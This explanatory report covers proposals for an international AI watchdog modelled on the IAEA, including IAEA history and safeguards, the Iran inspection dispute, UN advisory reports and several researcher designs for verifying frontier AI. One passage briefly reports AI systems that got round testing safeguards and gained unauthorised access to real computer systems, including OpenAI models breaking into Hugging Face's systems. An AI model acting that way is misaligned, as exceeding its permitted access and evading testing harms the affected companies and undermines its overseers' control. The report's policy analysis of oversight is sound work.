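# Proposals for an international AI watchdog and the role of the Gulf states

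## What an international AI watchdog is and where the idea came from

An international AI watchdog is a proposed body that would set standards for advanced artificial intelligence and check whether companies and states follow them. No such body exists. Its advocates usually compare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civil nuclear energy and inspects nuclear material to check that states are not secretly diverting it to weapons. The comparison became common in 2023. It returned in September 2026, when 22 leaders, including the foreign ministers of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain, asked UN members to explore founding such an institution. The President of the Republic of Finland published their appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, who launched the appeal with Finland's president, likened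 the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

### The basic terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is the trained program inside a product such as ChatGPT, and it is general-purpose if it can do many kinds of tasks, such as drafting a contract or finding a fault in software. Hausenloy and Dennis (2023), in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a working paper for the United Nations University, observed that stronger models will replace today's frontier models, and that experts have no agreed way to measure whether a model belongs to the frontier. This is a problem for a watchdog, which has to know which models its rules cover.

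The usual way around the difficulty is to use *compute*, the processing power that developers use to train or run AI. Engineers measure training compute as the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, in a training run. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and a developer can estimate the total before training starts, so a rule can set a threshold in FLOP. Hausenloy and Dennis warned that the link between compute and capability could weaken as algorithms become more efficient. A fixed threshold would then miss models that its drafters meant to cover.

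A *capability threshold* is a defined level of dangerous ability in a model that would trigger agreed action. One might be the ability to break into well-defended computer networks without human help. Such a threshold relates more directly to the dangers people worry about than a count of computations does, but someone has to test the model to find out whether it has reached the threshold, and tests can miss abilities. Hausenloy and Dennis gave the example of Stable Diffusion, a model built to generate pictures. Months after its release, outside researchers showed that with some further training it could produce music by generating images that represent sound. That discovery harmed nobody, but a test for dangerous abilities could miss one in the same way.

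*Verification* means having outsiders check that a state or company is doing what it has declared or promised. It differs from testing, which can show a good deal about what a model does but may not show whether the company runs the same model for its own staff, or whether it has trained a stronger one that it never declared. Those questions require verification and are harder to answer.

### Four jobs an international body might do

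People who agree that the world needs an AI watchdog may have different organizations in mind, because the term is used for four separate jobs.

One job of a watchdog is to assess the scientific evidence on what AI systems can do and how they fail, so that governments at least argue from the same facts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does this for the climate. The UN already has an Independent International Scientific Panel for AI. Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed both the panel's brief on the loss of human control over AI and the September 2026 Call in the same statement, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

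Setting standards means writing down what counts as adequate testing, security or reporting. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards for aircraft, and states enforce them by controlling access to their markets. A plane that leaves New York can land in Geneva without a new safety audit.

Inspection means sending people or instruments to check whether the standards are being met, which is what the IAEA is best known for. Enforcement means imposing consequences for a breach, and for this the IAEA relies partly on another body. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, describes the IAEA's leverage as a mixture of inspections, monitoring and the threat of action by the UN Security Council. Enforcement can also work without a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 governments founded in 1989 to combat money-laundering,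 relies on states reviewing one another and on the harm a bad review does to a state's reputation.

The signatories of the September 2026 Call want an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This looks more modest than the nuclear comparison suggests. The institution would set standards, but "enable verification" could mean either employing inspectors or agreeing on methods that others apply. It would also convene governments, but the text doesn't specify what they would do once they met.

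### What national institutes already do

National governments already do some of this work through AI security institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models. The United Kingdom and the United States both set one up in November 2023. Typically, a developer gives the institute a model before release, and its staff measure what the model can do and try to get round its safeguards. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credited the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through such evaluations and counted similar organisations in ten other countries.

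The American institute has changed more. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its focus to competitiveness and foreign threats. Its tasks then included evaluating AI capabilities that might endanger national security and making voluntary agreements with developers, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The administration renamed the institute again in October 2026.

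Cavanaugh and Camilleri noted that the British institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and depends on the developers' goodwill. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee included the lack of statutory powers for model access in its list of ten gaps in British policy.

Events in the autumn of 2026 showed how much that gap can matter. In September, press reports said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. The institute wrote that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini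 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* states as fact that the US administration had blocked foreign testers, whereas The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* attributes the request to reports and adds that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. Even in the more cautious account, access depended on the company's home government as well as on the company. Narayan acknowledged this when he said that anyone reliant on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

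Britain's new plans do not change this. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans place no obligation on AI developers. The European Union is the main exception to the voluntary pattern. Its AI Act lets the EU's AI Office demand documents from developers who sell in Europe, evaluate their models and fine them. Elsewhere, an international watchdog would face the same obstacle as the national testers, because a government that cannot compel a company to open its models cannot give an international inspector that power unless it first changes its law.

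### "An IAEA for AI": 2023

The best-known early version of the proposal came from the AI industry. On 22 May 2023, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *Governance of superintelligence*, a short post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and two other leaders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They thought the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for future systems far more capable than any that then existed.

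The post briefly proposed that any project above a certain level of capability or compute should come under an international authority. This authority could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a company deployed its model. The hope was that tracking compute and energy use would make this practicable. Companies would first adopt parts of the regime voluntarily, and individual countries would then put it into law. The post also suggested an agreed limit, backed by the new organisation, on how fast AI capability at the frontier could grow each year.

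The three authors wanted the agency to deal only with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and to leave matters such as what an AI may say to each country. Models below the threshold would need no licences or audits. The authors judged the risks of existing systems to be similar to those of other internet technologies, so the scheme would have placed no burden on anything OpenAI was selling in 2023, though that does not make the proposal insincere.

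Altman repeated the suggestion in Abu Dhabi in June 2023, as reported in The Star's *OpenAI CEO suggests international agency like UN's nuclear watchdog could oversee AI*. He was there on a world tour, so the location is not evidence of an Emirati initiative.

Guterres responded within days, telling reporters on 12 June that he would be "favourable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create it, not the UN Secretariat. The New Arab's *UN chief Guterres backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* also reported the support of Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. He wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation, which raised the question of where a watchdog might be based almost from the start.

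Hausenloy and Dennis raised doubts early. In September 2023 they argued that the UN could not oversee AI by copying any existing institution, because a few private companies, most of them American, held the safety expertise and compute, and the UN had little technical capacity. They proposed that the UN first build norms and consensus, to allow time for the capacity to regulate to grow.

### The UN advisory report of 2024

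Guterres had meanwhile promised an expert body, and on 26 October 2023 he convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI. It had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations, all serving in a personal capacity. Two came from the Gulf: Omar Sultan Al Olama, the UAE's minister of state for AI, and Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, a Saudi computer scientist. Under its terms of reference, the body was to consider a new international agency for AI.

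In their final report, published on 19 September 2024, the members declined to recommend a watchdog. They made seven other proposals: a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network for training officials and researchers, a fund for poorer countries, a framework for training data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to coordinate the rest. Of the four jobs, these proposals cover assessing the science and part of the work on standards, but not inspection or enforcement.

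The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI had mainly political reasons for not recommending an agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement. Its members concluded from more than 40 rounds of consultation and over 250 written submissions that nobody had yet made the case for one. They added that member states had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation. They also wanted something that the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

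They distrusted the nuclear comparison because nuclear energy involves well-defined processes and specific materials, many of them under state control, and nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide. They expected weaponised AI to be neither expensive to build nor difficult to hide. This objection to policing every harmful use of AI is hard to answer, but it has less force against a body that monitors only the training of frontier models, because that training needs a lot of expensive equipment. That is why Altman and his colleagues had hoped to rely on tracking compute.

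Nor did the members rule an agency out. If the risks became more serious and more concentrated, they wrote, states might have to consider an institution with exactly the powers that they were not then proposing. Its functions could include:

- developing safety standards and norms;
- monitoring systems that might threaten international peace and security;
- investigating reports of incidents and misuse;
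- verifying compliance with international obligations;
- coordinating the response to emergencies;
- promoting cooperation on peaceful uses.

They also named some possible triggers: the prospect of uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems, the deployment of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence". They saw no such signs in the systems of 2024.

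The members acknowledged that waiting for proof of danger risks a response that comes too late. They proposed that the scientific panel monitor for danger and that states make any decision. Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology and a member of the body, told the press that the body did not think an agency was necessary for the time being but was not saying "that we would never need something like that", as quoted in ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance*.

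Some of these 2024 judgements are now dated. The leaders who signed the September 2026 Call referred to AI systems that had got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. OpenAI has admitted that its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such incidents bear directly on the trigger about containment, but they do not meet the one about tracing, since the developer identified the models as its own. The advisory body left only the member states to decide whether such incidents are enough. The 22 signatures are some evidence that the appetite missing in 2024 has grown, though an undertaking to explore an institution is easy to sign.

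### Middle powers and the Gulf states

A *middle power* is a state that is not a great power but has enough wealth, skill or position to affect international rules. Middle powers have been unevenly represented in AI diplomacy. In a sample of seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, the advisory body found that Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States belonged to all seven, while 118 countries belonged to none. An institution founded through the UN would at least give those 118 countries a seat.

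The Gulf states are the six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council: Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. They are relevant to an AI watchdog in four ways. First, they have data centres, the buildings that house AI chips, on their territory and can decide whether to admit inspectors. Second, their state funds invest in AI companies, which gives them a say as shareholders but no regulatory authority. Third, they vote in international bodies, though they hold only six of the 193 votes at the UN and have little influence there unless others vote with them. Fourth, they could host the watchdog, which would need a seat and a headquarters agreement, a treaty with the host country covering its immunities, access and premises. The six have not acted together so far. Only Bahrain and the UAE were among the Call's original signatories, and the other four can still sign.

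## How the International Atomic Energy Agency works and how it was created

The IAEA has 182 member states. Its two tasks, promoting nuclear energy and checking that its use stays peaceful, conflict with each other. It does this checking through *safeguards*, a system of declarations, accounting and inspection. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that in 2025 the Agency's inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field and worked at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

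### The nuclear bargain

The Agency needs a safeguards agreement with a country before it can inspect it, even if the country is a member. Most countries have signed one because the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, requires it. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and to place all their nuclear material under safeguards. In return, they get access to civil nuclear technology. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), which promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

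The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have much lighter duties than its other members. Each has made a voluntary offer that lets the Agency check material at selected facilities but allows the state to withdraw material from the system. The Agency's finding for 2024 was therefore that this material "remained in peaceful activities or had been withdrawn from safeguards", as quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, accept safeguards only on particular plants and materials. If governments copied this arrangement unchanged for AI, inspectors would look hardest at countries that have no frontier models and least at the United States and China, which is roughly the reverse of what advocates of a watchdog want.

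### Safeguards step by step

A state under full safeguards starts by declaring its nuclear material and facilities. For each facility, it fills in a questionnaire on the layout, the amount and form of the nuclear material, and the material's route through the plant. For a new plant, it should send the first information as soon as it decides to build. The IAEA uses the answers to work out where to take measurements, according to its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022).

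The operator then keeps accounts of its plutonium or uranium, recording every delivery, shipment and loss, and the state sends reports to the Agency. Inspectors compare the reports with the accounts, and the accounts with what is in the plant. They count items such as fuel assemblies, measure some of them and take samples for laboratory analysis. Seals show whether anyone has opened a container since the last inspection, and cameras show whether anyone has moved it, so the inspectors do not have to measure everything again each time.

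The glossary lists several ways a state could cheat. A plant could overstate its losses, so that stolen material looks like waste. It could borrow material from another plant while the inspectors are present, or replace real fuel assemblies with dummies. It could also remove a little material at a time, so the Agency checks the balance over a long period as well as looking for sudden removals.

Measurements are never exact, so the Agency has to decide how much missing material matters. It uses the *significant quantity*, the approximate amount at which it cannot rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. How soon the Agency needs to notice a loss depends on the *conversion time*, the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. Estimates of this time assume that the state has already built and tested everything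 else it needs.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as a compound such as oxide; 1–3 months in used reactor fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same as for plutonium |
| Low-enriched and natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium | 3–12 months |

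Uranium-235 is the variety of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. It makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium, and enrichment raises its share. Most power reactors need less than 5 per cent, and weapons-grade uranium has about 90 per cent.

Inspectors have traditionally aimed to detect the loss of one significant quantity within about a month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months if the material is in used fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The one-month target is longer than the one to three weeks that a well-prepared state would need, so even an alarm raised on time could come too late. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too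 high. If that is right, the Agency should worry about the loss of 1 kg of plutonium or some 3 kg of highly enriched uranium, and measurement error alone can hide such losses at a large plant.

Once a year the Agency draws a conclusion about each state. If inspectors find a breach, they report it to the director general, who must take it to the Board of Governors, a committee of 35 member states. The Board decides whether the state has broken its agreement. If it has, the Board can call on the state to fix the breach immediately, and it reports the case to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can also impose penalties, but these affect only the Agency's help and the privileges of membership, so a state that needs little help can tolerate them. Diplomats acting for their governments make these decisions, often by vote, and the inspectors' role is limited to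 supplying the facts.

### Special inspections and the Additional Protocol

Routine inspections check whether a state's declaration is correct. They are much worse at checking whether it is complete, because inspectors mainly visit places the state has told them about.

The older remedy, which the Agency has almost never used, is the *special inspection*. If the Agency thinks a state's information and explanations are not enough for it to do its job, it can ask for more information or for access to places it does not routinely visit. Inspectors still cannot enter unless the state lets them in, and if it refuses, the Agency can only take the matter to the Board.

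The newer remedy is the *Additional Protocol*, an extra agreement that a state may sign. The Agency began work on it in 1993, after inspectors had found a secret weapons programme in Iraq, and the Board approved a model text in 1997. A state that signs agrees to describe its whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment and research that involves no nuclear material. It also agrees to let inspectors visit more kinds of places at short notice, usually 24 hours, and take samples from the surroundings, such as dust from a wall, which can show that somebody has enriched uranium nearby.

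Signing an Additional Protocol is voluntary, but states that sign may get fewer or less intensive inspections at some plants. The Agency can reduce inspections if it finds no sign of hidden nuclear material or activities and draws what it calls the *broader conclusion*, that all the nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. This is no incentive for states with something to hide. Iran signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021.

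### Why the first plan for nuclear control failed

This system took decades to build, and work on it began after a more ambitious plan had failed. In 1946 the United States, through its delegate Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would control the raw materials and run all dangerous nuclear activities itself. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on nuclear weapons first and controls later. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, reports one explanation: the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. On the same account, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) became possible only when both superpowers could destroy each other and both gained from keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

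The United States next tried to preserve its monopoly. A 1946 law stopped it from sharing nuclear information with other countries, and together with Britain and Canada it bought up almost all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc. But the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and Britain followed in 1952. Meanwhile, American companies began to fear that British and Canadian firms would take their markets, according to Fischer's history of the Agency's first forty years, which the IAEA itself published in 1997.

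President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a different approach in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN on 8 December 1953. The nuclear powers would give some of their nuclear material to an international agency, which would supply it to other countries for peaceful use. He hoped this would gradually reduce the stocks available for bombs.

### Who drafted the Statute

The Soviet Union was dismissive at first. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, objected that the scheme would spread weapons-grade material around the world. The American official Gerard Smith recalled having to explain to his own secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that Molotov understood the technical question better than Dulles did. When the Soviets asked how the Americans would prevent the spread, the best answer they got was that "ways could be found".

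On 1 May 1954 the United States told the Soviet government that it would found the agency with or without Soviet participation. Negotiations began in Washington in early 1955, based on an American and British draft of the *Statute*, the agency's founding treaty. The eight negotiating countries were the United States, Britain, France and five uranium producers: Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and, later, Portugal. They planned to agree on the text among themselves and set up the agency before inviting other countries to join.

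On 18 July 1955 the Soviet Union changed its mind, agreed to take part and offered the future agency 50 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched form. The group grew to twelve in February 1956, when the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India joined, and it finished its draft in eight weeks. Fischer regards the twelve as the Agency's main architects, although they made no structural changes to the draft they had inherited.

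Meanwhile, the American government had doubts of its own. Its nuclear officials had realised that promoting nuclear energy and controlling it were contradictory aims, and they were unsure whether effective safeguards were technically possible. One task force estimated that a single medium-sized chemical plant would need 40 full-time inspectors. John Hall of the US Atomic Energy Commission asked whether the country should abandon Atoms for Peace and concluded that it should not. He argued that withdrawal would embarrass the president and leave the market to suppliers who cared less about diversion. The government therefore backed an inspectorate, although nobody yet knew how to make inspection work.

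### What India and others objected to and won

India was the most determined opponent of strong safeguards. It wanted to put off the subject until the Agency was running, and then settle it with each government separately. It also objected to safeguards on natural uranium, which it planned to use in a reactor of its own, and argued that these safeguards would favour countries with uranium reserves. The draft also applied safeguards to each later generation of nuclear material, such as the plutonium that a reactor makes from supplied uranium. India's delegates replied that a country that accepted help in starting its programme would never be free of inspection.

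Another clause let the Agency require states to deposit with it any plutonium beyond what their reactors needed. The physicist Homi Bhabha, speaking for India, said this would allow "23 gentlemen in Vienna" to dominate the countries that accepted the Agency's help. Several developing countries compared the safeguards to neo-colonialism. France shared India's objection to safeguards on natural uranium, partly because it resented American efforts to stop it from getting the bomb.

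The United States, with British and Canadian support, defeated most of these attempts. But India obtained a phrase that limited the Agency's safeguards rights to those "relevant to the project or arrangement", and the French and Swiss delegates found a compromise on plutonium. Developing countries secured a provision in the Statute requiring the Agency to consider the needs of "under-developed areas", and a Polish amendment added the training of scientists to its functions.

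At the Soviet Union's request, the Statute obliges the Agency to report to the Security Council when its work raises questions of international peace and security. As a permanent member of the Council, the Soviet Union could then veto any action, an outcome Baruch's plan had tried to prevent.

### How the drafters shared out the Board seats

The Board of Governors was to hold most of the power, whereas in other UN agencies the conference of all members usually has the final say. The Board would approve safeguards agreements, appoint inspectors and judge compliance. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, could not change the budget, only send it back to the Board with recommendations.

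India proposed the formula for sharing out the seats. It divided the world into eight regions and gave lasting seats to the five members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy including the production of source materials". The text did not name the five, but everyone understood them to be the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. The most advanced country in each region without one of these five also got a lasting seat, which brought in Brazil, India, South Africa, Japan and Australia. Belgium and Portugal would alternate in one seat, and Czechoslovakia and Poland in another. A further seat went to a supplier of technical assistance, and in practice four Nordic countries took turns holding it. The General Conference would elect the other ten members, for a total of 23.

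Nine of the twelve drafting countries thus gave themselves permanent places, and the other three got a place every second year. The arrangement was self-serving, but India's formula still governs the Board's composition. The Board has since grown to 35 members, and the top five have become a top ten. The formula favours countries with technical standing and raw materials. Australia, which has a single research reactor and no nuclear power stations, has kept its seat because it produces uranium.

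### From the founding conference to the NPT

The conference that finished the Statute opened in New York on 20 September 1956, with 82 states present. Its rules favoured the draft, because an amendment needed the support of two-thirds of the participating states and delegations had eight working days to propose one. The conference excluded the People's Republic of China, and the government on Taiwan held China's place with American support. According to Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), in *Atoms for Peace*, all the participating states supported the final text and seventy signed it on 26 October. Bechhoefer later wrote in *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that the most significant feature of the talks was "that they succeeded". The Statute took effect on 29 July 1957, and the Agency settled in Vienna, a location that both the United States and the Soviet Union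 could accept.

The new Agency had few powers. The only legal duty a state took on by joining was to pay its share of the costs. Safeguards applied to material or equipment that a state obtained through the Agency, and to deals between other countries if those countries asked for them. The founders expected states to compete for the Agency's uranium and so accept inspection, but few did, and the planned large pool of nuclear material never came about. Importers found it just as cheap to buy from the manufacturers, and many members of the US Congress preferred to supply friendly countries directly, since the United States could then choose the recipients and apply its own safeguards.

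Thailand, apparently at American prompting, proposed the most important change made at the conference, which allowed the Agency to also apply safeguards to any of a state's nuclear activities at that state's request. Some delegates thought this naive because no sensible government would ask to be inspected, and a committee saw no need for a clause on recovering the costs. But when the NPT obliged dozens of states to request safeguards on all their nuclear material, the Thai clause became a legal basis for those safeguards.

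The IAEA that governments agreed to in 1956 was a supply organisation with optional inspections. Inspection became its main task thirteen years after its statute took effect, through a separate treaty that the founders had not planned. People who cite the IAEA as a precedent for an AI watchdog usually have in mind the inspectorate of the 1970s and later.

### Iraq before 1991 and North Korea

Iraq was a member of the NPT, and in the 1980s inspectors regularly visited the nuclear material it had declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They reported nothing wrong. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council forced it to accept much more intrusive inspections, which uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors had not been entitled to enter. Iraq's accounts of its declared material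 had been roughly in order, so the inspection system had worked as designed but still missed a weapons programme. This is the Agency's worst failure of detection and the reason for the Additional Protocol.

North Korea let the Agency's inspectors in under a full safeguards agreement in 1992 and declared a small amount of separated plutonium. Laboratory analysis of samples suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In February 1993 the Agency demanded a special inspection of two sites that it suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. The Agency's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which called on the country to comply but imposed no sanctions.

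The United States then negotiated its own deal in 1994, which froze North Korea's plutonium production for eight years. When that deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, so catching its false declaration had delayed the bomb but not prevented it.

### Iran and the state of inspection in 2026

The dispute with Iran also began when inspectors detected traces of uranium at sites that Iran had never declared. The Agency spent years asking for an explanation. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel started bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. The Agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and at the end of the month Iran suspended cooperation with the Agency under a new law.

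Iran and the Agency signed an agreement in Cairo in September 2025 on restarting inspections, but it was not in effect when Grossi addressed the General Assembly in October. Inspectors had by then returned to some sites, but not to the three plants the United States had bombed (Massoud, 2025, *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran but barred from US-bombed sites*). A second war broke out on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear facilities.

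On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in twenty years. Twenty-three members voted in favour, Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight abstained, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Iranian foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei replied that the alleged breach resulted from the American and Israeli attacks, as quoted in Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks help to explain why Iran has kept inspectors away since June 2025, but they cannot explain the original finding, which came before them and concerned older traces of uranium.

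By November 2026 the Agency could check almost nothing in Iran except the nuclear power station at Bushehr. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* quotes the Agency's report of 13 November, which said that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. The main worry is a stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, which the Agency put at 440.9 kg before the first attacks. That stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235. The Agency's "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one weapon, is 25 kg, which is why it is often said that Iran had enough for ten weapons if it enriched the material further. The Agency believes that more than 200 kg of the stock is still at one site, but no inspector has been able to confirm it.

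The Agency has also never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing prevented it. The Agency does not know exactly where the plant is or what state it is in, according to a confidential report obtained by Reuters and summarised in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access to nuclear sites* (Weiss, 2026).

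Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in November that inspectors would not return to the damaged facilities until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. The same report notes that Grossi had said a month earlier that there was no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities, which is reassuring but does not establish where the uranium is.

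### Has the Agency failed?

The case against the Agency is that it missed Iraq's programme, could not stop North Korea, and has lost track of Iran's most dangerous material. Its last resort is to refer a country to the Security Council, which can do little when a permanent member protects that country. *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) quotes Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, who called the referral of Iran "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China would block any pressure. When Grossi briefed the Council in October 2026, Russia and China even voted against putting the subject on the agenda, but they lost 11 to 2.

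Defenders of the Agency answer that its job is to detect violations and that governments never gave it the power to stop them. The Statute supports this defence, since it lets the Agency inspect, report and withdraw its own help but leaves any further action to the Security Council, as the Soviet Union wanted. The cases of North Korea and Iran also support it. Inspectors caught both countries before the Board reported them, but powerful states did not agree on what to do next.

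The defence that others withheld force from the Agency does not apply to Iraq, because the Agency had not found anything there to act on. The Additional Protocol addresses that weakness, but only in states that accept it. The defence also covers Iran less well in 2026 than it did in 2025, because inspectors cannot detect much in a country they cannot enter, and they have no means of getting in if its government refuses.

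Iran makes the opposite complaint, that the Agency is too useful to powerful states, and has accused it of aiding the Israeli and American attacks. Grossi rejected this "vigorously" and said nobody could believe an Agency report would set off military action. The Board's finding came only a day before the first bombs, but the timing does not show that Israel needed it as a reason to attack. The accusation matters even if it is false, because inspection depends on governments believing that what they reveal will not help an enemy choose targets.

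Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Fischer estimated in the 1990s that 40 to 50 countries were technically able to build a simple bomb. Although he had every reason to be generous to the Agency, he did not credit it with keeping the number of nuclear-armed countries low. He thought that most of the countries able to build a bomb held back for political reasons, such as the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. On that view, inspectors mainly help a government that has already decided against the bomb to convince its neighbours that its decision is sincere.

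## What powers the proposed AI bodies would have

Unlike the founders of the IAEA, people who propose an AI watchdog have mostly tried to settle its powers in advance. Their designs differ on who would be inspected, what triggers action, what the body may demand, who decides, and what happens after a breach. The most detailed designs come from researchers, not governments.

### An agency that inspects projects

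*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes building an International AI Agency in stages. This is the design closest to the IAEA. The agency would write safety standards for frontier AI, check whether companies and states follow them, and help more countries share in the benefits. It would therefore face the same conflict as the IAEA between promoting a technology and policing it.

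The agency would inspect the companies that train frontier models and the data centres where they train them. Belfield expects only five to ten companies to be involved, because this training needs so much equipment. By 2030, he wrote, a single training run could use tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. The rules would apply to training runs that use more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). He would raise this threshold over time so that the rules still covered only a few models.

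National regulators would carry out most of the oversight. A company would have to notify its government before a large training run and, in time, show that the run was acceptably safe. It would also have to protect the model from theft and let independent testers examine it. The international agency would start by checking whether companies had published the safety plans they had promised, and then add remote checks on how data centres use their chips. It would introduce inspections last, and only in states that agreed to them. Belfield would send inspectors only to the largest data centres, perhaps just to examine randomly chosen racks of chips for signs of tampering. He recalls that in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets.

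Penalties would come from a second treaty, the *Secure Chips Agreement*, because the agency could not punish anyone itself. Belfield modelled this treaty on the NPT. Its members would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not meet the agency's standards. Stockpiling would help a state only briefly, because each new generation of chips soon makes the last one uncompetitive. The agreement could work with few members, since the companies that control the supply are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

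Belfield doubts that China would join such an agency. He expects American export controls, fear of Chinese espionage and general hostility to keep China out, and thinks the members are more likely to be American allies. Large importers of chips that have no effective rules for frontier AI, such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia, might resent limits on what they could buy. Critics of the NPT have long complained about a similar division between states, and Hatz reports the same objection to other AI plans that rely on a "club" of advanced countries.

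The design also depends on frontier training continuing to need enormous computing power in one place. Belfield concedes that he would find it much less attractive if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use far less compute. The design's early stages also require national AI security institutes to pool their findings, which looked more likely in 2024, before the American institute shifted its attention to competitiveness.

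### An organisation that certifies states

A year earlier, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) had proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions (states or other territories with their own laws). It would check whether a jurisdiction's rules met an agreed standard and whether the jurisdiction enforced them. The jurisdiction's own regulator would deal with the companies. International civil aviation works in much the same way. The twelve authors, two of whom worked for Microsoft, also borrowed from the international bodies that regulate shipping and combat money laundering. They left out military and intelligence systems because they expected progress there to be slower.

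To earn a certificate, a state might have to require three kinds of licence:

- **For models** above a compute threshold, for example 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer would describe its training method, data and hardware to the regulator in advance, and the regulator would be able to check that the run took place on that hardware.
- **For companies** that train with more than a set amount of compute. They would have to show that their systems were secure and that they had obeyed earlier rules.
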